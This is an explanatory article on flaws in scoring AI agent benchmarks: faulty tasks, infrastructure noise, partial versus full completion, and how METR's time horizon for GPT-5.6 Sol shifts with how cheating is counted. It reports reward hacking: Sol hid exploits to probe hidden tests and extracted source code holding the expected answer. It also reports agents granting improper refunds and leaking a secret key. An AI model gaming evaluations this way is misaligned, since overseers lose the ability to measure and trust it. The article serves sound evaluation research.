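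In the checklist, Zhu and colleagues also recommend that the software detect when an outside service fails during a run and stop the evaluation, much as Inspect does by default. They count a badly formatted answer as a true failure, as Inspect does, but only if the task specified the format. They also ask for baseline comparisons. An agent that does nothing is an easy baseline to run, and a single run on τ-bench would have exposed the problem.

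### Faulty tasks and confused customers in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found that faults in the same airline tasks lowered the models' scores. When they removed the 25 faulty tasks out of 50, the 13-model average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They therefore describe the models' capability as "under-elicited" by nearly 50%, meaning that the test measured only about half of what the models could do.

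The score is pass^5, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. For T tasks, with nᵢ attempts at task i and cᵢ successes, the general formula is

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts and nine successes, for example, a task counts as C(9, 5)/C(10, 5), or 126/252, which is one half.

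Occasional errors by a simulated customer can lower this score sharply, just as lost attempts can. The customer in τ-bench is a language model, and it can stray from its instructions. In one task it books a new flight when it should not, in another it confuses the direction of travel, and in a third it cancels when it should have asked for a certificate.

Other faults affect every attempt. The tool for upgrading a cabin changes the price but not the cabin, and a mismatch in data types makes the scorer reject correct actions. Nine tasks have expected answers that contradict the airline's policy, and five of those answers are to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation. An agent can pass those five tasks only by breaking the policy, so a safety claim that treated a pass as evidence of obeying company rules would be backwards.

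The 40% figure is also biased, because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost never passed, and the rubric for their automated check covers only attempts marked as failures. That method can find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, such as those of the do-nothing agent. That agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^5 would also be 38% if the two teams used the same 50 tasks. This is well above the 20.8% average of the 13 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so even that low average could include undeserved passes.

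People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues chose. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Judged against Kirgis and colleagues' list, about a third of GPT-5's flags and about a quarter of Claude's were false alarms. A revised score should come with the list of excluded tasks, as theirs does.

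Even on the corrected set, pass^5 leaves out behaviour that matters for safety, because it counts an improper refund the same as any other failed task. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a grader to find cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

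### Correct answers outside CORE-Bench's accepted range

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results by running the original code. In December 2025, according to *Insights*, a page of updates from the group that runs the leaderboard, Sayash Kapoor announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the benchmark using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The leaderboard page for *Claude Code* gives the automatic score as 77.78% (35 of 45 tasks). After people checked the answers by hand, the score was 95% (about 43 tasks), according to the news site Aigazine. The 17% underestimate that Kirgis and colleagues cite is therefore a difference of 17 percentage points, or roughly eight tasks.

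Some research code gives different results from run to run, so the benchmark's creators ran each task three times and calculated a range in which a further result should fall 95% of the time. For three runs, the usual formula gives the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the scorer would accept anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. But three runs are too few to show how much a correct answer can vary. If all three gave exactly 0.8124, the range would have no width, and an agent that rounded its answer to 0.812 would fail.

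The fault lowers the score, as METR's scoring bug did. This could change a safety claim. Suppose a company had decided to add safeguards once a model could reproduce 80% of such research. The same answers would put the model below the threshold if they were scored at 78% and far above it if they were scored at 95%.

Hand-checking only one model's results also makes its score hard to compare with others. Aigazine compares the 95% with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.1, but those are automatic scores from the leaderboard. Strict ranges may have rejected some of the older models' correct answers too. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes much of the improvement to the new scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored only 42% with the group's standard scaffold, so even before any grades were corrected, changing the tools around the model added 36 points.

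### Scanning transcripts for faults

Researchers found most of these problems by reading transcripts, which is slow. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the reading in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). They wrote four "scanners", each a set of instructions for a model to look for one kind of fault in a transcript, and ran each one with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners looked for agents seeing the answer, tools failing, easily guessed answers, and unclear answer formats. People and scanners used the same severity scale.

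| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a fault |
| 1 | Possible fault, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| 2 | Clear fault that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the evaluation |
| 3 | Clear fault that changes whether attempts pass or fail |

Transcripts rated 2 or above counted as flagged. Flags therefore include faults that had no visible effect on the score, so a flag rate of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of the results are wrong.

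Mohl and colleagues report verified issues in five benchmarks, some of which push scores up and others down.

| Benchmark | Faults that can raise the score | Faults that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Answers appear in plotting code or results files, and some are easy to guess | Unstated precision, and "light blue" marked wrong when the answer is "blue" |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Agent finds the later human fix in the project's history | Hidden tests require names or locations that the task never mentions |
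| KernelBench | None listed | Conflicting instructions about the form of the answer |
| CVE-Bench | Agent uses keys or exploits it has apparently memorised | Unclear format for sending stolen data |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | One task has a single-digit answer, so a guess works one time in ten | None listed |

Some of the cases labeled "verified" are weak. The human reviewers rated the KernelBench conflict as only a possible fault, and the one agent that tried to exploit the Terminal-Bench task failed.

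In one CVE-Bench attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 used a website's secret key without looking for it, apparently because it had seen the key in training. Whether this is a fault in the benchmark depends on what the score is meant to show. Memorised keys inflate a measure of how well a model finds weaknesses for itself, but they are part of the danger if the score is meant to show what an attacker could do with the model against a known weakness. Both scanner models and the human reviewer gave this attempt a 1.

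The scanners' accuracy varied widely. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of human-confirmed faults that the scanner caught, and the second is the share of its flags that people confirmed. Both figures account for reviewers checking more flagged transcripts than a random sample would contain.

| Fault | GPT-5.4: caught / confirmed | Sonnet 4.6: caught / confirmed |
|---|---|---|
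| Easy to guess | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% |
| Agent saw the answer | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% |
| Tool failure | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% |

The scanners did worst at detecting tool failures. About five in six of GPT-5.4's flags were false, and Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the real cases. Commands often fail in agent transcripts, and a scanner can't distinguish the failures the benchmark's designers intended from real faults. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out Python packages because installing them is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing packages as a fault. Real faults, such as timeouts and failed calls to outside services, were harder to spot among the intended difficulties.

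These percentages are rough. Reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures in the sample, so the 74% could plausibly be anything from 42% to 100%. They could also see the scanners' output while grading, which may have biased their judgements towards it. The scanners are useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read first, but their flag rates aren't accurate enough to correct a score.

### How many clean transcripts are enough?

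An evaluator who reads some transcripts and finds no faults may want to claim that faults are rare. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts this takes. Suppose a share p of transcripts contain a fault and a reviewer notices a share s of them. The chance that one transcript yields a detected fault is ps, so the chance of finding none in n transcripts is

(1 − ps)ⁿ.

To rule out a fault rate of p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For a fault rate of 5% and a reviewer who notices 80% of faults, ps is 0.04. Since 0.96 to the 74th power is just under 0.05, the reviewer needs 74 clean transcripts, which Mohl and colleagues round to 75. At the same fault rate, 59 are enough if the reviewer misses nothing, and 119 are needed with a scanner that misses half the faults.

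Ruling out a lower rate requires reading more transcripts. Mohl and colleagues say that ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes 99 transcripts with a perfect reviewer and 199 with the weak scanner. But the formula gives those numbers for a rate of 3%. For 2.5%, it gives 119 and 239.

The calculation treats transcripts as independent, but attempts at the same task often aren't. If a reviewer reads five attempts at each of 15 tasks and the faults lie in the tasks, the 75 transcripts give little more information than 15 would. Even a perfect reviewer who found no faults could rule out only fault rates above about 18%. Reading one attempt at each of 75 tasks is better if the benchmark has that many. The result also applies only to the model that produced the transcripts, because another model might look in the project history or guess where the first one didn't.

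The formula also assumes that someone confirms every apparent fault, so that false alarms don't count. It covers only faults that show up in transcripts, so a reviewer could read all 75 correctly and still miss a bug in the scoring code.

### When the computer runs out of memory

Some faults come from the computers that run the test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent command-line tasks to do inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

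The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly. Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six different allowances. The table shows three of them, and the middle score is inferred from the other changes Anthropic reports.

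| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between the first two rows, most of the errors disappeared but the score hardly changed. Anthropic explains that most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a solution. If so, dropping crashed attempts would be a mistake here. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 500 successes and 58 crashes. The success rate is 50% if crashes count as failures and 53% if they are dropped, and 50% would be closer to the truth. The scores alone don't show whether Anthropic's explanation is right, though. Errors fell by 3.7 points while successes rose by about 2, so as many as half of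 the attempts that no longer crashed may have succeeded.

When memory was raised above three times the recommended amount, successes rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. At least 2 points of that gain must have come from attempts that would not have ended in an infrastructure error under the tighter limit. The extra memory let agents try methods they couldn't have used otherwise, such as installing large software packages. This effect doesn't show up in an error count, because a slower or weaker attempt that runs to the end looks like an ordinary failure.

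It isn't always clear whether a crash is the model's failure or the benchmark's. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and if the memory limit is tight, the container crashes before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Whether the crash should count against the model depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, as it does with limits on time and tokens.

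Scarce computing resources lower a model's score, which makes the model look safer in a hacking test. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, that would mean a limit of about three times the recommended amount. That limit is sensible for comparing coding models, but it may be too low to support a claim about danger, because scores start to climb beyond it and an attacker can rent a bigger computer.

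The effect is smaller on less demanding tests. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

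### Repairing a benchmark after release

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between agents, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

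The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach, and fixed 19 tasks. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Some of the overlong replies still count as errors because of the setup: Claude Sonnet 5 often struggled to stay within its output limit, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies. They also removed two tasks because of refusals, so the new score no longer counts those refusals as failures.

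Users can now tell from the version number whether old results are still valid. A change in the first digit means the agent's task or environment has changed, so evaluators have to run the attempts again. A change in the second means only the scoring has changed, so they can regrade stored attempts. A change in the third marks an edit that doesn't affect results, such as a correction to the documentation.

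## Partial progress and full completion in long tasks

Pass/fail scoring works well enough on tasks that take a few minutes, but on a task that would take an expert 20 hours, an agent can do most of the work and still fail. Evaluators can report how often an agent finishes or how far it gets, and the two measures can give very different impressions of the same attempts.

### A simulated network attack with 32 steps

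UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network, to test whether agents can sustain a long attack on their own. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database.

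Software checks off each step the agent reaches, and an attempt counts as complete only if the agent reaches all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The agent learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress. If the budget runs out after the agent reaches step 20, the attempt scores 20 out of 32 and doesn't count as complete.

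In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of the same model and for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Published | Completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | At least 19.2 |
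| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | At least 9.6 |

The last two averages are lower bounds, calculated only from the completed attempts. Six completed attempts contribute 192 steps, so the average across all ten is at least 19.2, even if the other four completed no steps.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. If both Mythos checkpoints had a true rate of 45%, their completion counts over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6 had no completions in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The Decoder's report on UK AISI's earlier GPT-5.5 results gave two completions, not three, and a difference of one completion changes the rate by ten percentage points.

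Completing the task also shows less than the phrase "full network takeover" suggests, because the simulated network has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already reach.

### Same average, different attempts

The table below shows four invented models with ten attempts each.

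| Model | Steps reached | Average steps | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 every time | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 30 every time | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 16 every time | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| D | 32 four times, 6 four times, 4 twice | 16 | 4 of 10 |

The completion rate makes A and B look equally harmless, even though B is two steps from taking over the network. A slightly better model, or a person who can do those two steps, could finish the attack. The average distinguishes A from B but makes C and D look the same. An attacker who can try five times has a 92% chance of at least one success with D and, on this evidence, little chance with C.

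The average number of steps completed and the full completion rate constrain each other only loosely. For a task with S steps and a completion rate r, the average must lie between rS and S − (1 − r). If three of ten attempts complete a 32-step task, the average can be anywhere from 9.6 to 31.3 steps.

Having both numbers is still more useful than having one. Mythos Preview's April average of 22 means about 220 steps in ten attempts, of which the three completions account for 96. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's 16, so most of the six-step gap between the models comes from the three completions. Publishing all ten step counts would save readers this arithmetic and show whether Opus 4.6 resembles C or had a mixture of near-misses and early failures.

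Averages count every step equally, although some steps are surely harder than others. Completing sixteen steps, half the total, doesn't necessarily mean getting through half the difficulty or ten of the 20 hours of work.

Where an agent stops also matters. UK AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never completed the network, so UK AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

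### Why 20.6% and 72.6% don't make a gain of 52 points

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 office and professional computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amounts among messy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through and ask the user about an inconsistency.

*OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark's June 2026 paper from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, explains that pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that made no real progress and one that did most of the work but missed a final check. The benchmark therefore compares the computer's final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can satisfy in any order.

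*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that uses the benchmark, gives formulas for both scores. With N tasks and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 on task i,

Partial = (100/N) × Σ sᵢ

Binary = (100/N) × Σ 1{sᵢ = 1},

where 1{sᵢ = 1} is 1 if the agent earned full credit on the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of 0%.

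Claude Opus 4.8 had the best binary score in the June paper, at 20.6%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 72.6% for the new model. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that agents improved by 52 points in three months.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| What earns credit | Fully completed tasks | Share of checkpoints satisfied |
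| Tasks | All 108 | 82 that work offline |
| Benchmark release | 24 June | 8 August |

Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in June, so about 34 of the 52 points are the difference between two ways of scoring the same model. The other 18 points are the difference between two partial scores, but those scores come from different sets of tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, also warns that tasks and grading changed between the June and August releases. OpenAI labelled its figure as a partial score on the offline set, so whoever dropped the label would be responsible for the mistake.

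OpenAI's announcement gives no binary score for Astra, but Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists both partial and binary scores for other models. Entries with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 31% to 39% of tasks. If Astra resembles them, full completion rose by roughly 11 to 19 points from June. This is a guess based on other models' results on a different set of tasks.

People who follow *OSWorld 2.0* disagree about which score to put first. Epoch AI charts binary scores, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because it separates them better. The choice can reverse a ranking. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher partial score with maximum reasoning effort than with medium effort (41.5% versus 33.9%), but a lower binary score (8.3% versus 9.3%, a difference of one task).

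Missing attempts may affect these scores as well. Snorkel AI's highest binary score is 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5. No whole number of completed tasks out of 108 gives that figure (47 would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%), but 43 out of 97 does. If that was the count, 11 tasks have no score, and the rate over all 108 could be anywhere from 39.8% to 50%. The June figure of 20.6% doesn't fit 108 tasks either, because 22 completions would round to 20.4%, but one missing task would explain it. The leaderboard lists no denominators, so I infer the missing tasks only from the arithmetic.

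Neither score shows what else the agent did during the task. In one OSWorld 2.0 attempt, an agent uploaded a software project and leaked a secret key with it. OSWorld 2.0 reports such side effects separately, so a high completion score doesn't mean the agent worked safely.

### How to label an attempt that ran out of budget

An attempt that runs out of tokens or time counts as a failure within that limit, but it doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

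UK AISI estimates that six of its shorter hacking tasks would take an expert more than eight hours each. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Someone who saw only the capped results might have thought the sixth task marked the limit of the model's skill.

UK AISI keeps the low cap so that new results can be compared with old ones, and it includes the phrase "with 2.5M tokens per task" when it explains how to read a result. This practice is worth copying, because "Not completed within 100 million tokens" is only slightly longer than "failed" and prevents most misreadings.

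Budgets can also change which model looks better. OSWorld 2.0 limits the number of steps an agent can take. Each step is one round of looking at the screen and acting, whereas a step in UK AISI's network attack is a stage of the task. Snorkel AI lists results for three step limits.

| Step limit | GPT-5.5: binary / partial | Claude Opus 4.7: binary / partial |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13% / 46.7% | 4.6% / 20.3% |
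| 300 | 13% / 49.5% | 13% / 39.8% |
| 500 | 13% / 49.5% | 13.9% / 49.1% |

At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completes nearly three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, but at 500 steps Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead. The step limit constrained Opus 4.7 more because it took only one action per step in these runs, while GPT-5.5 could take several.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. Evaluators don't need a new run for each budget. If attempt i ends with score sᵢ and first reached that score after κᵢ tokens, the average score of N attempts at a budget of t tokens is

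S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1{κᵢ ≤ t}.

For example, suppose three of ten attempts finish, one after 20 million tokens, one after 45 million and one after 90 million. The completion rate is then 10% at a budget of 20 million tokens, 20% at 50 million and 30% at 100 million. The method assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller budget.

The end of the curve shows whether the budget was limiting the model. McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of the budget and divide it by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get points per tenfold increase. In the example, the last doubling added 10 points, or about 33 points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when it is below 1 point. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) similarly says that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the metric has to take spending into account.

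On The Last Ones, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, and so had the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which was already completing most of the steps. For the three models in between, a failure at 100 million tokens is weak evidence about what they would achieve with a larger budget. The April version of Mythos Preview was also still improving at the limit.

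The denominator matters for these curves, as it does for any other rate. In UK AISI's April chart, the curves for Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex average 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If those five attempts were better than the rest, the average would rise at that point without any agent making progress.

To judge whether the token budget limited a single attempt, an evaluator can check when the agent last reached a new step. If the agent reached step 18 after 20 million tokens and then spent 80 million more without progress, a larger budget would probably not have helped. If it reached step 18 after 98 million tokens, the budget may well have stopped it from going further. A server crash could leave the same step count, so the log should also record why the attempt ended.

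OSWorld 2.0 records whether the agent handled each kind of difficulty in a task, was blocked by it or left it untested. A difficulty counts as untested if the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut around it. These labels would suit other long tests. Under this scheme, the April result on Cooling Tower would count Mythos Preview's ability to attack industrial equipment as untested.

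The right budget depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, while results at low budgets indicate what people with less money could do. An agent that finishes only after 90 million tokens could pass a safety test run at a low budget and still be dangerous when used by a well-funded attacker.

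## METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it falls to 50%, and calls that length the model's 50% time horizon. In June 2026, METR published three such estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270. All three came from the same attempts and differ only in how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

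### From pass/fail results to a time horizon

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. For the remaining tasks, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

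The agent makes six attempts at each task, and a scorer passes or fails each one. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards 0% on long ones. If t is the task's human time, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 8 to 16.

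An agent can consistently succeed or consistently fail at individual tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One faulty or exploitable task can therefore shift all six attempts at it in the same direction.

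### What METR counted as cheating

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

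These attempts don't fit the categories used so far, because nothing crashed, the model didn't refuse, and the scorer may well have returned a pass. Someone has to look at how the agent got the pass and decide whether to overrule it. In METR's usual procedure, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged attempts before settling the scores, and any cheating they miss still counts as success.

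METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold, but its summary doesn't give the rate or the number of attempts affected. METR cautions that how often a model cheats can also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
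| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes. The last figure, nearly seven working weeks, would put Sol far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves several informative long tasks with no data. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, which includes the second and third figures and much of the first figure's interval.

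The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes neither 71 nor 270 hours. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. This accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts turned out, but not for uncertainty about the labels, which stay fixed.

### How relabelling two attempts moves the curve

A small invented data set shows how this can happen. An agent makes 44 attempts at tasks of three lengths and cheats twice, both times on 16-hour tasks.

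| Human time | Attempts | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fitting the curve under each rule, with every attempt weighted equally, gives these results.

| The two cheating attempts | Overall success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 36 of 44 (82%) | 9 hours |
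| Discarded | 36 of 42 (86%) | 15 hours |
| Successes | 38 of 44 (86%) | 40 hours |

Counting the two attempts as successes instead of failures hardly changes the overall success rate, but it more than quadruples the horizon. If they count as failures, the fitted curve drops below 50% between four and 16 hours. If they count as successes, the curve is still at about 66% at 16 hours and slopes more gently, so it doesn't reach 50% until 40 hours, although the data contain no task longer than 16 hours. METR's figure of more than 270 hours is also far beyond the task lengths its suite can measure.

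The effect is this large because there are only four attempts at 16 hours. Suppose there were 20 instead, with five honest successes, 13 honest failures and the same two cases of cheating. The horizon would be about 8.5 hours with the cheating counted as failure and 10.4 hours with it counted as success.

Discarding attempts can also make the confidence interval very wide. In the first data set, it leaves one success and one failure at 16 hours. If an analyst draws 42 attempts at random from the remaining 42, with repeats allowed, nearly a quarter of such samples will include the success but not the failure. Without a failed long attempt to lower the curve, the estimate can more than double. An upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, probably comes from the same problem on a larger scale.

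### Too few long tasks

METR's suite has few difficult tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks when METR (2026) introduced it in January, of which 31 took eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more. The tasks also fall into about 80 groups of related tasks, according to METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), so the suite provides less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests.

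The human times are also less reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (not the same five as the 16-hour tasks) and used estimates for the other 26. Errors in those estimates would shift points on the curve horizontally, regardless of the pass/fail labels.

Adding long tasks does narrow the interval. The January version raised their number from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the intervals soon widened again for newer models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its estimate of about 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

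A handful of tasks can distort the curve even without cheating. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about an earlier version of the suite, discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved none of the six tasks that take people two to four hours. Those failures pulled the fitted curve below the confidence intervals for shorter tasks on either side of the one-hour mark, where the model had done better. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests the model may have failed them because developers were cautious about hacking skills in early 2025. If so, weakness in one subject lowered the model's estimated horizon for software work in general.

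The treatment of cheating also mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, gives that model a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The choice of rule multiplied Sol's estimate by at least 24, but only roughly doubled GPT-5.4's if those figures are right.

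### Should cheating count as failure?

METR's standard rule makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure software skill. An agent that copies the expected answer from hidden source code hasn't written the program, and a customer with the same problem wouldn't have an expected answer to copy. Counting the attempt as a success would credit the agent with days of skilled work it didn't do.

But an agent that fails in this sense may have been able to solve the task honestly and cheated because the shortcut was quicker. If Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, 11.3 hours understates its ability.

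Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated raises the same problem as dropping refusals, because the remaining attempts may not be typical. For example, they would be misleading if Sol cheated mainly on the tasks that were hardest to do honestly.

Kirgis and colleagues also describe an argument for counting cheating as success. On this view, "a win is a win", because an agent that gets the result by an unexpected route has still shown some ability. That could be a fair reading of a hacking test, since smuggling an exploit into a submission to expose hidden tests takes skill. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so evaluators should ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the environment. Sol's extraction of the hidden source code would fail that test, because it would stop working if somebody moved the file. The extraction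 is evidence of skill at finding weaknesses, but little evidence that Sol can do a task that takes a person 270 hours.

Relabelling the cheating attempts can't show whether the model could have completed those tasks honestly. To find out, METR would have to close the loophole or clarify the rules, then run the tasks again. The model might still cheat in some other way, but each honest attempt would provide a result where METR now has to make an assumption. Until then, a report can give the cheating rate separately, because cheating matters whether or not it reveals anything about the model's skill.

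### What METR concluded about the risk

METR trusted none of the three horizons, but it still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also didn't believe that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

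METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The trend does make 270 hours implausible. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Sol's evaluation came only four months after Opus 4.6. Going from 12 to 270 hours would take about 19 months at one doubling every 131 days, the pace METR measured for models released since 2023, and about 13 months at one doubling every 89 days, its figure for models since 2024. But the trend is weak evidence against a model suddenly jumping ahead of it, which is the case that would matter most. METR's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the other benchmark scores, which its summary doesn't list.

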